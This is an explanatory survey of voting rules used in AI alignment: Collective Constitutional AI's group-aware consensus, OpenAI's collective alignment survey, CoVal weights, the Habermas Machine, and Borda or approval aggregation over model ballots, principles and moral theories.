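In 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. They turned the answers into a constitution, a written list of principles for training a model. In Anthropic's method, called constitutional AI, a model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a given principle. These choices replace some human ratings as training data.

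*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 1,002 adults recruited to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted spam.

Participants voted on Polis, a website that shows people one statement at a time and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 votes per person, which implies about 1,125 voters, so the vote total apparently includes people they later excluded. CIP then removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or impossible to act on in training, which left 275.

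Letting people agree with as many statements as they like is close to approval voting. But nobody voted on all the statements. Even if every vote had been on the 275 remaining statements, they would have averaged only about 139 votes each.

Participants saw statements that other people had written. Polis can also show them the results so far, and the Computational Democracy Project, which maintains the software, concedes that this invites criticism. Huang and colleagues don't list such a display among the parts of their web app. Earlier votes still affect what people see, because Polis is more likely to show a statement if many people have agreed with it, as Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis*. The software also favours new statements and those that help distinguish groups of voters.

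### Group-aware consensus

The organisers didn't simply choose the statements with the most agreement. They used **group-aware consensus**, a measure that is high only if every major group of opinion supports a statement. Polis first places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and divides them into between two and five groups. The score of a statement s is then

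GAC(s) = Π_g P(agree | g, s),

where P(agree | g, s) is the share of group g's votes on the statement that are "agree". The score is the product of these shares and lies between 0 and 1. Passing lowers it just as much as disagreeing does.

Suppose 100 people form a group of 70 and a group of 30.

| | Agreement in group of 70 | Agreement in group of 30 | Overall approval | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
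| Principle X | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| Principle Y | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 |

X wins by approval and Y by group-aware consensus. The product does not weight the groups by size, so a vote in the smaller group affects the score more. One extra supporter raises Y's score by 0.02 in the group of 30 but by less than 0.01 in the group of 70.

In practice, Polis adds one to each group's count of agreements and two to its count of votes. The Computational Democracy Project explains that this sets the estimate at 50% before anyone has voted and avoids dividing by zero. Here, these additions change the scores only slightly, to 0.19 and 0.35.

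The software found two groups among the American participants. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723. To reach it, a statement with equal support in both groups needed 85% in each, and one with unanimous support in one group needed 72.3% in the other.

So a statement could not pass if most of the people who voted on it rejected it. Approval voting gives a weaker safeguard when it picks a single winner, since Granic's voters elect B if they all mark only their favourite. But the safeguard depends on the cut-off, and the same cut-off is harder to meet with more groups. With five groups, a statement would need about 94% in each.

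Just over 28% of either group could keep a statement out, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates the smaller group's power when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But a minority has this power only if the software identifies it as a group or if it makes up enough of one. If 5% of participants object to a statement and everyone else agrees with it, it passes.

Chance also affected which statements passed. If the votes were spread evenly, the larger group cast about 90 votes on each statement and the smaller group about 49. Sampling error would then typically move the score of a statement with 85% support in both groups up or down by about 0.05. The median score was 0.70, so many statements were probably close enough to the cut-off that a different sample could have changed whether they passed.

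Participants agreed on most statements. Two exceptions were the statements that a chatbot should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account of the exercise, lists both among the statements left out for lack of consensus. Although the method excludes divisive principles, the model must still respond when a user raises a question they would have covered.

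The organisers also merged similar statements by hand and rewrote them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting list had 75 principles, according to Anthropic's *CCAI public comparison 2023* (2023). Merging stopped an idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted it separately. Anthropic was unsure this was right, because keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better.

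### What the public constitution changed

Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
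| School maths test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Both ratings are Elo scores, based on people's choices between the models in conversation. A model with a 22-point lead would be chosen about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the harmlessness gap only just significant, while Anthropic's account reports no significant difference.

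The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans, whatever their politics, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. But it was more willing to give factual answers to contentious questions. It explained the evidence when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model refused.

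This is weak evidence about how much the voters influenced the model. Anthropic thinks it was probably a mistake to train both models on the same prompts, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them. No one measured whether the model followed particular principles, as *C3AI* (2025) also points out. The comparison is better evidence that a public constitution leaves a model's abilities intact.

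CIP later repeated the process with smaller communities, including Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning to society after long prison terms. According to CIP's *Community Models*, each group voted on Polis and chose principles by group-aware consensus. CIP then had an existing model draft an answer, check it against the constitution and revise it, rather than training a new model.

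All three groups completed a constitution, but they made little use of the chatbots afterwards. CIP concluded that shared rules matter most when one system serves a whole institution, such as a hospital or school district, because people with a personal chatbot can ask it for what they want. It also found that people easily agree on values like fairness but struggle to say what these require of an AI. Many people may therefore approve of a broad principle but disagree about how a model should behave.

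### OpenAI's survey and its Model Spec

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, to rank responses to prompts and explain their choices. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, with four responses to each. Three of the responses represented different opinions on how best to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models at the time.

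A ranking of four responses is a complete Borda ballot, and its first choice can be counted as a plurality vote. But OpenAI used the rankings to learn whether people agreed with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, not to choose a winning response for each prompt. The researchers gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, had it rank the same four responses according to the text, and compared its rankings with the participants'.

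On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec. Even with an average of 80%, there could be prompts on which most participants disliked the model's top-ranked response.

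OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and tested whether the wording brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and justifications and wrote the proposals. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants wanted a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed.

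OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, deferring others, and rejecting others as impractical or contrary to its principles. Reviewers also considered dangers that a person judging a single conversation might not think of, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final wording matched what they had meant. The votes were therefore advisory, and the choice of which disagreements to act on probably mattered more than any counting rule.

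### CoVal: ratings instead of rankings

Participants in the same study also said what they wanted from a response. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published this part as a dataset in *CoVal*. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate criteria of their own, which no other participant saw. The cleaned dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, with about 17 participants per prompt.

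In the full version of the dataset, the weight of a criterion is

weight = average rating × n^(1/4),

where n is the number of people who rated it. A response's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total that any response could achieve.

The fourth root means that extra raters add little. Sixteen times as many people only double the weight.

| Criterion | Ratings | Average | Sum of ratings | Weight |
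|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a participant | 10 from its author | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ready-made, divisive | 10 from 12 people, −10 from 4 | 5 | 80 | 10 |
| Ready-made, mildly popular | 5 from 16 people | 5 | 80 | 10 |

A criterion that only one person has judged, and strongly wants, counts as much as one that 12 of 16 people want just as strongly. Unlike rankings and approvals, ratings can record how much people care, but this formula loses part of that advantage by favouring criteria with a single judge.

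It also gives extra weight to near-duplicates. If five people separately write the same criterion and each rate it 8, the five versions have a combined weight of 40, whereas a single criterion that all five rated 8 would have a weight of 12. This could matter in practice, because in a published example about universal basic income, four of the 13 criteria are differently worded requests for real-world data or examples.

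The shorter version, CoVal-core, reduces this problem. A language model, with human review, merges criteria with the same meaning and keeps up to four of the highest-rated, mutually compatible ones. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. On basic income, the full list includes one criterion for a clear, one-sided answer and others for presenting both sides, but the core list keeps only the balanced approach.

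To test the scores, 982 people ranked three responses to prompts from a set of 140. When two responses had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one just over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the combined ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly with the full version and 76% with the core version. Hitzig and colleagues built that ranking by averaging each response's position, which is equivalent to a Borda count if everyone ranks the same responses. Averaging removes much of the variation between individuals, so the combined ranking is easier to predict than one person's choice.

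The two versions did almost equally well, so the unusual weights don't seem to have done much harm on these responses. Hitzig and colleagues used the scores to compare several of OpenAI's models. They recommend using the scores as a diagnostic tool, because a higher score isn't always better.

### The Habermas Machine

The exercises described so far either choose from a fixed list or use people's votes as evidence. The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, writes new options for a group to consider. Members first write down their opinions on a question. A language model drafts several statements that might represent the whole group, and the system predicts how each member would rank them and combines these predicted rankings to select one. Members then criticise the selected statement, and the model revises it. Unlike people in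 a one-off survey, members learn something about each other's views from the statement.

The system combines the rankings with the **Schulze method**, which compares options through chains of majority victories. A chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory, and one option ranks above another if it has the stronger chain to the other. Among the 100 raters from earlier, Red beats Blue by 60 to 40, Blue beats Green by 70 to 30, and Green beats Red by 55 to 45. Green's direct victory over Red has a strength of 55, but Red's chain to Green through Blue has a strength of 60, so Red ranks above Green. Red also ranks above Blue, because its direct victory has a strength of 60 and Blue's chain to Red through Green has a strength of 55. Red therefore wins, whereas a Borda count would elect Blue.

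The Schulze method always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, so it would choose D for Granic's voters. It never elects a Condorcet loser. Adding a near-duplicate of an option also can't change whether any other option wins, provided that everyone ranks the two versions next to each other. This is useful when one language model writes all the drafts, since some are likely to be similar.

A good counting rule is less useful if the group has no position that most members can accept. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) object to the idea that disagreements come from misunderstanding and that people would share an aim if they could find it. They cite Tessler's work in describing this view. They think societies function despite disagreements that no argument can remove, and that searching for a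 common aim may lead one group to impose its values on another. This objection is weaker against a simple compromise. Granic's voters, for example, could all accept D as their second choice without agreeing on anything else.

### Good principles can make a poor constitution

Collective Constitutional AI had people judge principles separately and then assembled the most popular ones. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, found that people may judge a whole constitution quite differently from its parts.

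One study compared two constitutions of ten principles each, neither of which came from a vote. The first was produced by inverse constitutional AI (ICAI), in which a language model infers principles from people's choices between responses. The second was produced by the study's own method, Grounded Constitutional AI (GCAI), which also uses the reasons people gave for such choices and survey answers about how AI should behave in general.

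Of the 51 people who saw both constitutions, 41 preferred the GCAI version for their own use and 10 preferred the other. When Bell and colleagues asked which should govern AI for the US population, 40 preferred the GCAI version and 10 preferred the other, with one tie.

Another 50 people each rated six single principles, three from each constitution, from 1 to 5, and showed no such preference. For personal use, the ICAI principles averaged 4.57 and the GCAI principles 4.44. The GCAI principles scored slightly lower on all nine questions, though most of the gaps were within the margin of error.

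Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution's value depends on how its principles work together. The texts suggest that this is because principles can repeat each other. Nearly all of the ICAI principles ask for clear, detailed and relevant answers, and two of them are "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer" and "Provide detailed informative content about the topic". Each is hard to object to, but the later ones add little. The GCAI constitution also covers false information, harm and bias. All 70 free-text answers that mentioned valuing safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the GCAI constitution.

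Counting approvals for one principle at a time can't detect this. Suppose a constitution has room for three principles, 95% of people approve each of three versions of "be clear", and 90% approve "don't mislead people". The three versions of "be clear" take all three places. Group-aware consensus gives the same result if the approval rates are equal across groups. In Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers guarded against this by merging similar statements by hand.

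Bell and colleagues tested only one pair of constitutions, so the size of the effect could be specific to those texts. The single principles also scored so close to the top of the scale that their ratings had little room to differ.

### How these conditions differ from the laboratory

| | Granic's uninformed groups | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per person on the same options | 8 | 1 | 1 |
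| Information about others | Totals from earlier elections | Statements that others wrote | Almost none |
| Who wrote the options | The experimenter | Mostly participants | Language models |
| Voter's stake in the result | About 24 to 60 cents per election | The rules of a chatbot | Possible changes to a chatbot's rules |

Since people answer only once, the first elections in the laboratory are the most relevant. The worst option won most of those under plurality, few or none under Borda, and a number in between under approval. If an organiser counted only first choices in a survey like OpenAI's, participants would have no later round to correct a bad result. Laboratory findings about groups that learn to unite against the worst option are much less relevant, as are findings about polls and about voters who respond to the current leader.

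Borda's main weakness is that voters can hurt a strong rival by ranking it below its true place in their preferences. This is also less of a concern in surveys, because participants rarely know which rival to rank lower. In Kube and Puppe's experiment, most people who voted once without knowing others' preferences ranked sincerely, even with money at stake. Survey participants have even less reason to misreport their preferences, but they also have less reason to think carefully, so careless answers may be a bigger problem than strategic ones.

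Laboratory results on how many options people mark under approval voting may not carry over to public exercises. Granic's uninformed voters often marked too few options to defeat B reliably. On Polis, where people judge each statement without seeing its rivals, they agree with most statements. The median score of 0.70 corresponds to about 84% agreement in each of the two groups. At that level, voters may approve so many options that their votes no longer separate the best from the merely acceptable, as happened in Granic's example when everyone marked three options and C tied with D.

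The organiser's choice of options may matter as much as the rule. Granic put a compromise on the ballot, but three of OpenAI's four responses were included to represent different opinions. This makes first choices more likely to split, and the list may not include a good compromise. If we remove D from Granic's example, Borda elects C, the best remaining option for the group. But under approval voting, voters who know nothing about each other's preferences now mark only their favourite, because their second choice is worth 60 and the three options average about 67. B then wins with 3 votes to 2 each for A and C, as it does under plurality.

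Participants in Collective Constitutional AI could add a missing compromise, but people who had already finished voting would not see it. If organisers repeated such an exercise and published the results each time, participants would learn which groups the software had found. An organised faction could then block a popular principle under group-aware consensus by getting just over 28% of one group to withhold agreement.

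## When models, principles or moral theories cast the votes

The ballots discussed so far came from people answering for themselves, but the same rules can also combine ballots that a computer fills in on a person's behalf, answers from several language models, or rankings implied by written principles and moral theories. Most of these ballots are produced without information about the others and without any stake in the result, so there is neither the means nor the motive to rank a strong rival insincerely low. The results for sincere ballots therefore apply more directly here than in most human elections. The main risk is that a ballot misrepresents the person, principle or theory it stands for.

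### Models that stand in for people

In the 2019 WeBuildAI project, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a non-profit that distributes donated food. They trained a model of each stakeholder's preferences, had each model rank the possible recipients of a donation, and combined the rankings with a Borda count. Using models removes Borda's main practical drawback, which is that people have to rank a long list for each decision.

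*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether general-purpose language models can fill in ballots like people. In an earlier experiment, 180 students had voted on which of 24 possible projects in Zurich to fund with 60,000 Swiss francs. Yang and colleagues had 180 copies each of GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2, both released in 2023, vote on the same projects. They used four kinds of ballot, none of them plurality: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, distributing ten points, and ranking a top five for Borda-style points.

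The table shows how closely the resulting rankings of the projects agree. A value of 1 means two rankings agree on every pair of projects, 0 means they agree on half of the pairs, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Voters | Agreement between the four ballots | Agreement with the students' result | The same, with student profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.81 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
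| LLaMA-2 | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.12 |

For the last column, each copy of the model received a short profile of one student's interests from a survey. Even then, replacing the students with GPT-4 Turbo changed the result more than giving the students a different ballot did. When a copy and its student each chose five projects, they had about two in common, compared with about one if they had picked at random. The profiles also made GPT-4 Turbo vote for projects in the student's district and favourite category more often than the real students did.

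On approval ballots, the students approved between 2 and 24 projects, while GPT-4 Turbo usually approved about five. A model could therefore predict a person's ranking correctly and still misjudge how many projects that person would approve. The order of the list also affected the votes. Reversing it changed LLaMA-2's collective result so much that the agreement between the two results was −0.2. Organisers could reduce this problem by shuffling the list for each copy of the model, but that wouldn't make the ballots represent people more accurately.

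### Ranking infinitely many policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, apply voting to whole policies. A policy sets what an automated system does in every situation it might meet. They assume that each person has a reward function, which scores every action in every situation. These scores have no common scale, so adding them across people is unreliable. Doubling all of one person's scores can change which policy has the highest total, even though that person's favourite policy stays the same and nobody could detect the difference by watching the person act. Rankings avoid this problem because they don't depend on the scale of the scores.

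A policy can mix actions in any proportion, so there are infinitely many policies, and we can't compute a Borda score by counting how many a person ranks below a given one. Alamdari and colleagues instead describe each policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The possible sets of frequencies form a solid shape with flat sides, and a person's value for a policy is a weighted sum of its frequencies. The policies the person likes less than a given one therefore lie on one side of a flat cut through the shape. The share of the volume on that side serves as the policy's rank, and it equals the chance that the person prefers the policy to one drawn at random.

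Each person ranks a policy above some share of all policies, and the policy's Borda score is the sum of these shares. Under approval voting, each person approves every policy they rank above at least a fixed share α of all policies. If α is 1, people approve only their favourites, which is plurality voting.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A robot divides its time among three tasks, and each of three people cares only about a different one. If a policy gives a person's task a fraction x of the time, that person prefers the policy to a fraction 1 − (1 − x)² of all possible divisions.

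| Division of time | Share of policies beaten, for each person | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| All on one task | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Half on each of two tasks | 0.75, 0.75, 0 | 1.50 |
| A third on each task | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 | 1.67 |

Borda chooses the equal division, as does approval when α is 0.55. When α is 0.75, each person wants at least half of the robot's time, so the most approved policies satisfy two people and give the third nothing. Under plurality, a winning policy satisfies only one person. Approval with a strict threshold therefore fails to choose compromises, as plurality does. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone prefers to at least 37% of the others, so approval with a lenient threshold can always satisfy everybody.

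When ranks are measured by volume, near-duplicate actions can distort the choice of a policy, just as near-duplicate options can distort an ordinary Borda count. Suppose the robot in the example has two equally good ways to do the third task, and its designer lists them as separate actions. A random policy then spends half of its time on that task on average, so giving the task a third of the time beats only 26% of policies for the person who cares about it, down from 56%. The best Borda policy now divides the time between the first two tasks and drops the third, for a score of 1.75, even though people's preferences and the robot's abilities are unchanged.

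Alamdari and colleagues also propose a rule that maximizes the lowest share in the table. The duplicate action shifts this rule's result in the opposite direction, and the third task gets just over half of the time.

They compared the rules in a simulation in which an inspector could visit one of five warehouses at a time to prevent incidents. The simulated people cared about different warehouses and scored incidents on different scales. The table uses the Gini index to show how unequally each rule treated them. The index is 0 if everyone ends up equally far along the range from their worst to their best possible result, and higher if some do much better than others.

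| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total of everyone's scores | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Highest lowest share | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Plurality did best for one person and ignored almost everyone else. Borda produced more equal results than approval in both settings, although equality is not part of its definition. Approval and Borda scored nearly the same on a second measure, which rewards high gains as well as equal ones.

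Computing the winner can be hard. Alamdari and colleagues show that no fast method can reliably find even an approximate plurality winner, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false. Finding the exact approval winner is also hard when α is above 7/8, and it is not known how hard this is for Borda. In the simulation, with 243 possible situations, each rule took less than ten minutes to compute.

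### Several models and one correct answer

Developers also use voting to get better answers from language models. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) reviewed 52 systems in which models work together. Most of these systems either let one model decide or used plurality voting.

Zhao and colleagues then had ten copies of the same model answer multiple-choice questions. Each copy ranked all the answers without seeing the other ballots. The researchers counted the same ballots under each rule, so any difference in accuracy comes from the rule. The table averages the results over eight models, all from 2024 or earlier.

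| Question set | Answers to choose from | One ballot at random | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 4 | 64.4% | 66.6% | 66.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10 | 35.1% | 36.1% | 36.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 80.9% | 82.5% | 82.1% |

Voting improved results by 1 to 2 percentage points, but the average gap between plurality and Borda was less than half a point. The gap was sometimes larger for individual models. On MMLU-Pro, Borda scored 2.3 points higher than plurality with Llama 3 8B and 1.6 points lower with GLM-4 9B. Copies of one model probably make many of the same mistakes, which no counting rule can correct. Zhao and colleagues didn't test approval voting.

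Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, reported larger gains for Borda. For each question, they collected eight ranked lists of answers from a model and compared the Borda winner with the most common answer from eight ordinary responses. Their six tasks included common-sense questions and unscrambling words. Across ten models, Borda's average advantage ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-4 Turbo to almost 5 points for GPT-3.5.

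These gains come partly from a difference in prompts, because the ordinary responses came from a prompt that asked for only one answer. On a task about completing factual statements, the ranked method was already ahead when each list contained only one answer. Every rule counts such lists in the same way, so that gain must have come from the prompt. But the prompt probably isn't the whole explanation, because accuracy didn't consistently improve when Wang and colleagues took the top answer from a single ranked response, without any voting.

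For all ten models, Borda had the lowest average accuracy of the three ranked rules tested. The other two were instant-runoff voting, which eliminates answers in rounds, and a rule that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Both rely more on first choices than Borda does. Approval voting, applied to the ranked lists, did about as well as an ordinary majority vote.

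Models can also vote on each other's answers. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) studies models that debate before deciding. Its prompt for simple voting lists the group members' final answers, and each model names one. If three models give different answers and each votes for its own, the vote is tied. A ranked or approval ballot could break the tie by recording which of the other answers each model prefers.

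Accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of how well a rule handles conflicting preferences. Suppose seven models rank the answers to a factual question as Granic's voters ranked their options. D, everyone's second choice, was a good compromise in Granic's experiment, but as an answer to a factual question it is either right or wrong. If B is right, it should win even though four of the seven models rank it last. The best rule for such questions depends on how often models' first and second choices are correct, which a developer can measure.

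A rule can also score well on accuracy while always ignoring the same minority, as long as that minority is usually wrong. When people disagree because they want different things, accuracy doesn't measure the harm of ignoring a minority. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest a test of how well a group's decision represents its members' preferences.

### Principles as voters

The principles in an AI constitution can conflict too. For instance, the more helpful of two responses may also be the more harmful one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats each principle as a voter that compares every pair of responses and chooses the one that follows the principle better. Each response is a point in a space of features, and each principle is a direction in that space. The further a response lies in that direction, the better it follows the principle. The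 developer fits a reward model to all the principles' choices.

Unanimity matters more here than with human raters, because a few principles will all agree more often than a large group of people. If each voter independently had a 90% chance of preferring the better response, three principles would all prefer it 73% of the time, while 100 raters would almost never be unanimous. A reward model that violates unanimity could favour a response that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful than the alternative.

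Ordinary training can produce such violations of unanimity, but for weighted-sum rewards, evenly spread comparisons of equal size prevent them. With these comparisons, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the reward model the average direction of all the principles, after scaling them to the same length. A change that is an improvement under every principle is therefore also an improvement under the reward model.

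The average doesn't always follow the majority, however. Suppose two of three principles reward only helpfulness and the third rewards only harmlessness. Helpfulness then gets twice the weight of harmlessness. A response that is one unit more helpful and three units more harmful than its rival has a total score one point lower (2 − 3 = −1), and so a lower average, although two of the three principles score it higher.

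*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* proves that such conflicts with the majority remain even with ideal data, but questions whether following the majority is desirable. If votes are split between two principles, majority rule switches entirely from one to the other as the share of votes passes 50%. An average changes gradually, which seems better here because a slight gain in helpfulness shouldn't justify unlimited harm.

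Averaging makes the result depend on how often the constitution repeats a concern. If it contains three versions of "be clear", clarity gets three votes. A counting rule that handles near-duplicate options well can't fix this, because the duplicates here are voters rather than options. Someone has to merge the principles or give them weights.

### Moral theories as voters

People who are unsure which moral theory is correct can weight each theory by their credence in it, meaning how likely they think it is to be true. Credences add up to 100%, so splitting a theory into two similar versions divides its weight between them.

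The philosopher William MacAskill proposed in 2016 that people who are unsure which moral theory is right should combine the theories' rankings with a Borda count, weighting each theory by their credence in it. His proposal is for theories that only rank options, or whose scales of better and worse have no common unit, so there are no comparable values to average.

Suppose someone has to decide whether to tell a dying friend an upsetting truth. They can tell the friend now (Tell), tell only if the friend asks (Wait), or keep the truth hidden (Hide).

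| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Tell > Wait > Hide |
| Second | 35% | Hide > Wait > Tell |
| Third | 25% | Wait > Hide > Tell |

Tell is the option most likely to be best, with a probability of 40%, and acting on the most probable theory would also lead to Tell. But theories with a combined credence of 60% rank it last, so choosing it would repeat the divided-majority problem within one person's moral reasoning. Wait has the highest weighted Borda score, at 1.25, compared with 0.95 for Hide and 0.80 for Tell, because every theory ranks it first or second.

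Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner would also choose Wait, but MacAskill preferred Borda because, with four or more options, those rules can require someone who becomes more confident in a theory to switch to an option that the theory ranks below the previous winner. This can't happen under Borda, because giving a theory more weight adds more to an option's score than to the score of any option the theory ranks below it.

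Near-duplicate options can still change the winner when theories are weighted by credence. Suppose we add a second way of hiding the truth, which all three theories rank directly below Hide. Hide then beats Wait by 1.95 to 1.90.

Another objection is that a theory may leave some options incomparable. Suppose the second theory still ranks Hide above Tell but gives no way to compare Wait with either. This differs from a tie, because any slight improvement to Wait would break a tie with Hide in Wait's favour but wouldn't settle how two incomparable options compare. A Borda count still requires a score for Wait under this theory, and the result depends on how we assign it.

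| Treatment of Wait under the second theory | Tell | Wait | Hide | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.60 | Wait |
| Ranked second | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.95 | Wait |
| Ranked last | 1.15 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Tell |
| Tied with both other options | 0.975 | 1.25 | 0.775 | Wait |

Treating incomparable options as tied is not neutral, because it gives Wait the same score as ranking it between the other two would. The theory doesn't rank it there, and another way of completing the theory's ranking would make Tell the winner.

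Approval voting doesn't require a complete ranking, and its count is simpler than Borda's. Each theory approves the options that are acceptable under it, and each approval is weighted by the credence in that theory. Suppose an option is acceptable if the theory ranks no other option above it. The second theory then approves both Wait and Hide, while the first approves only Tell and the third only Wait. Wait wins with 60%, ahead of Tell with 40% and Hide with 35%.

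This definition of acceptability works well here only because the second theory's ranking is incomplete. With the original three rankings, each theory would approve only its favourite, and Tell would win with 40%, as under plurality. If each theory also approved its second choice, Wait would win with 100%. Some moral theories justify this leniency because they permit several options that are good enough. A theory that requires people to do the best they can permits only its top choice, so it would approve a compromise only under a standard brought in from outside the theory.
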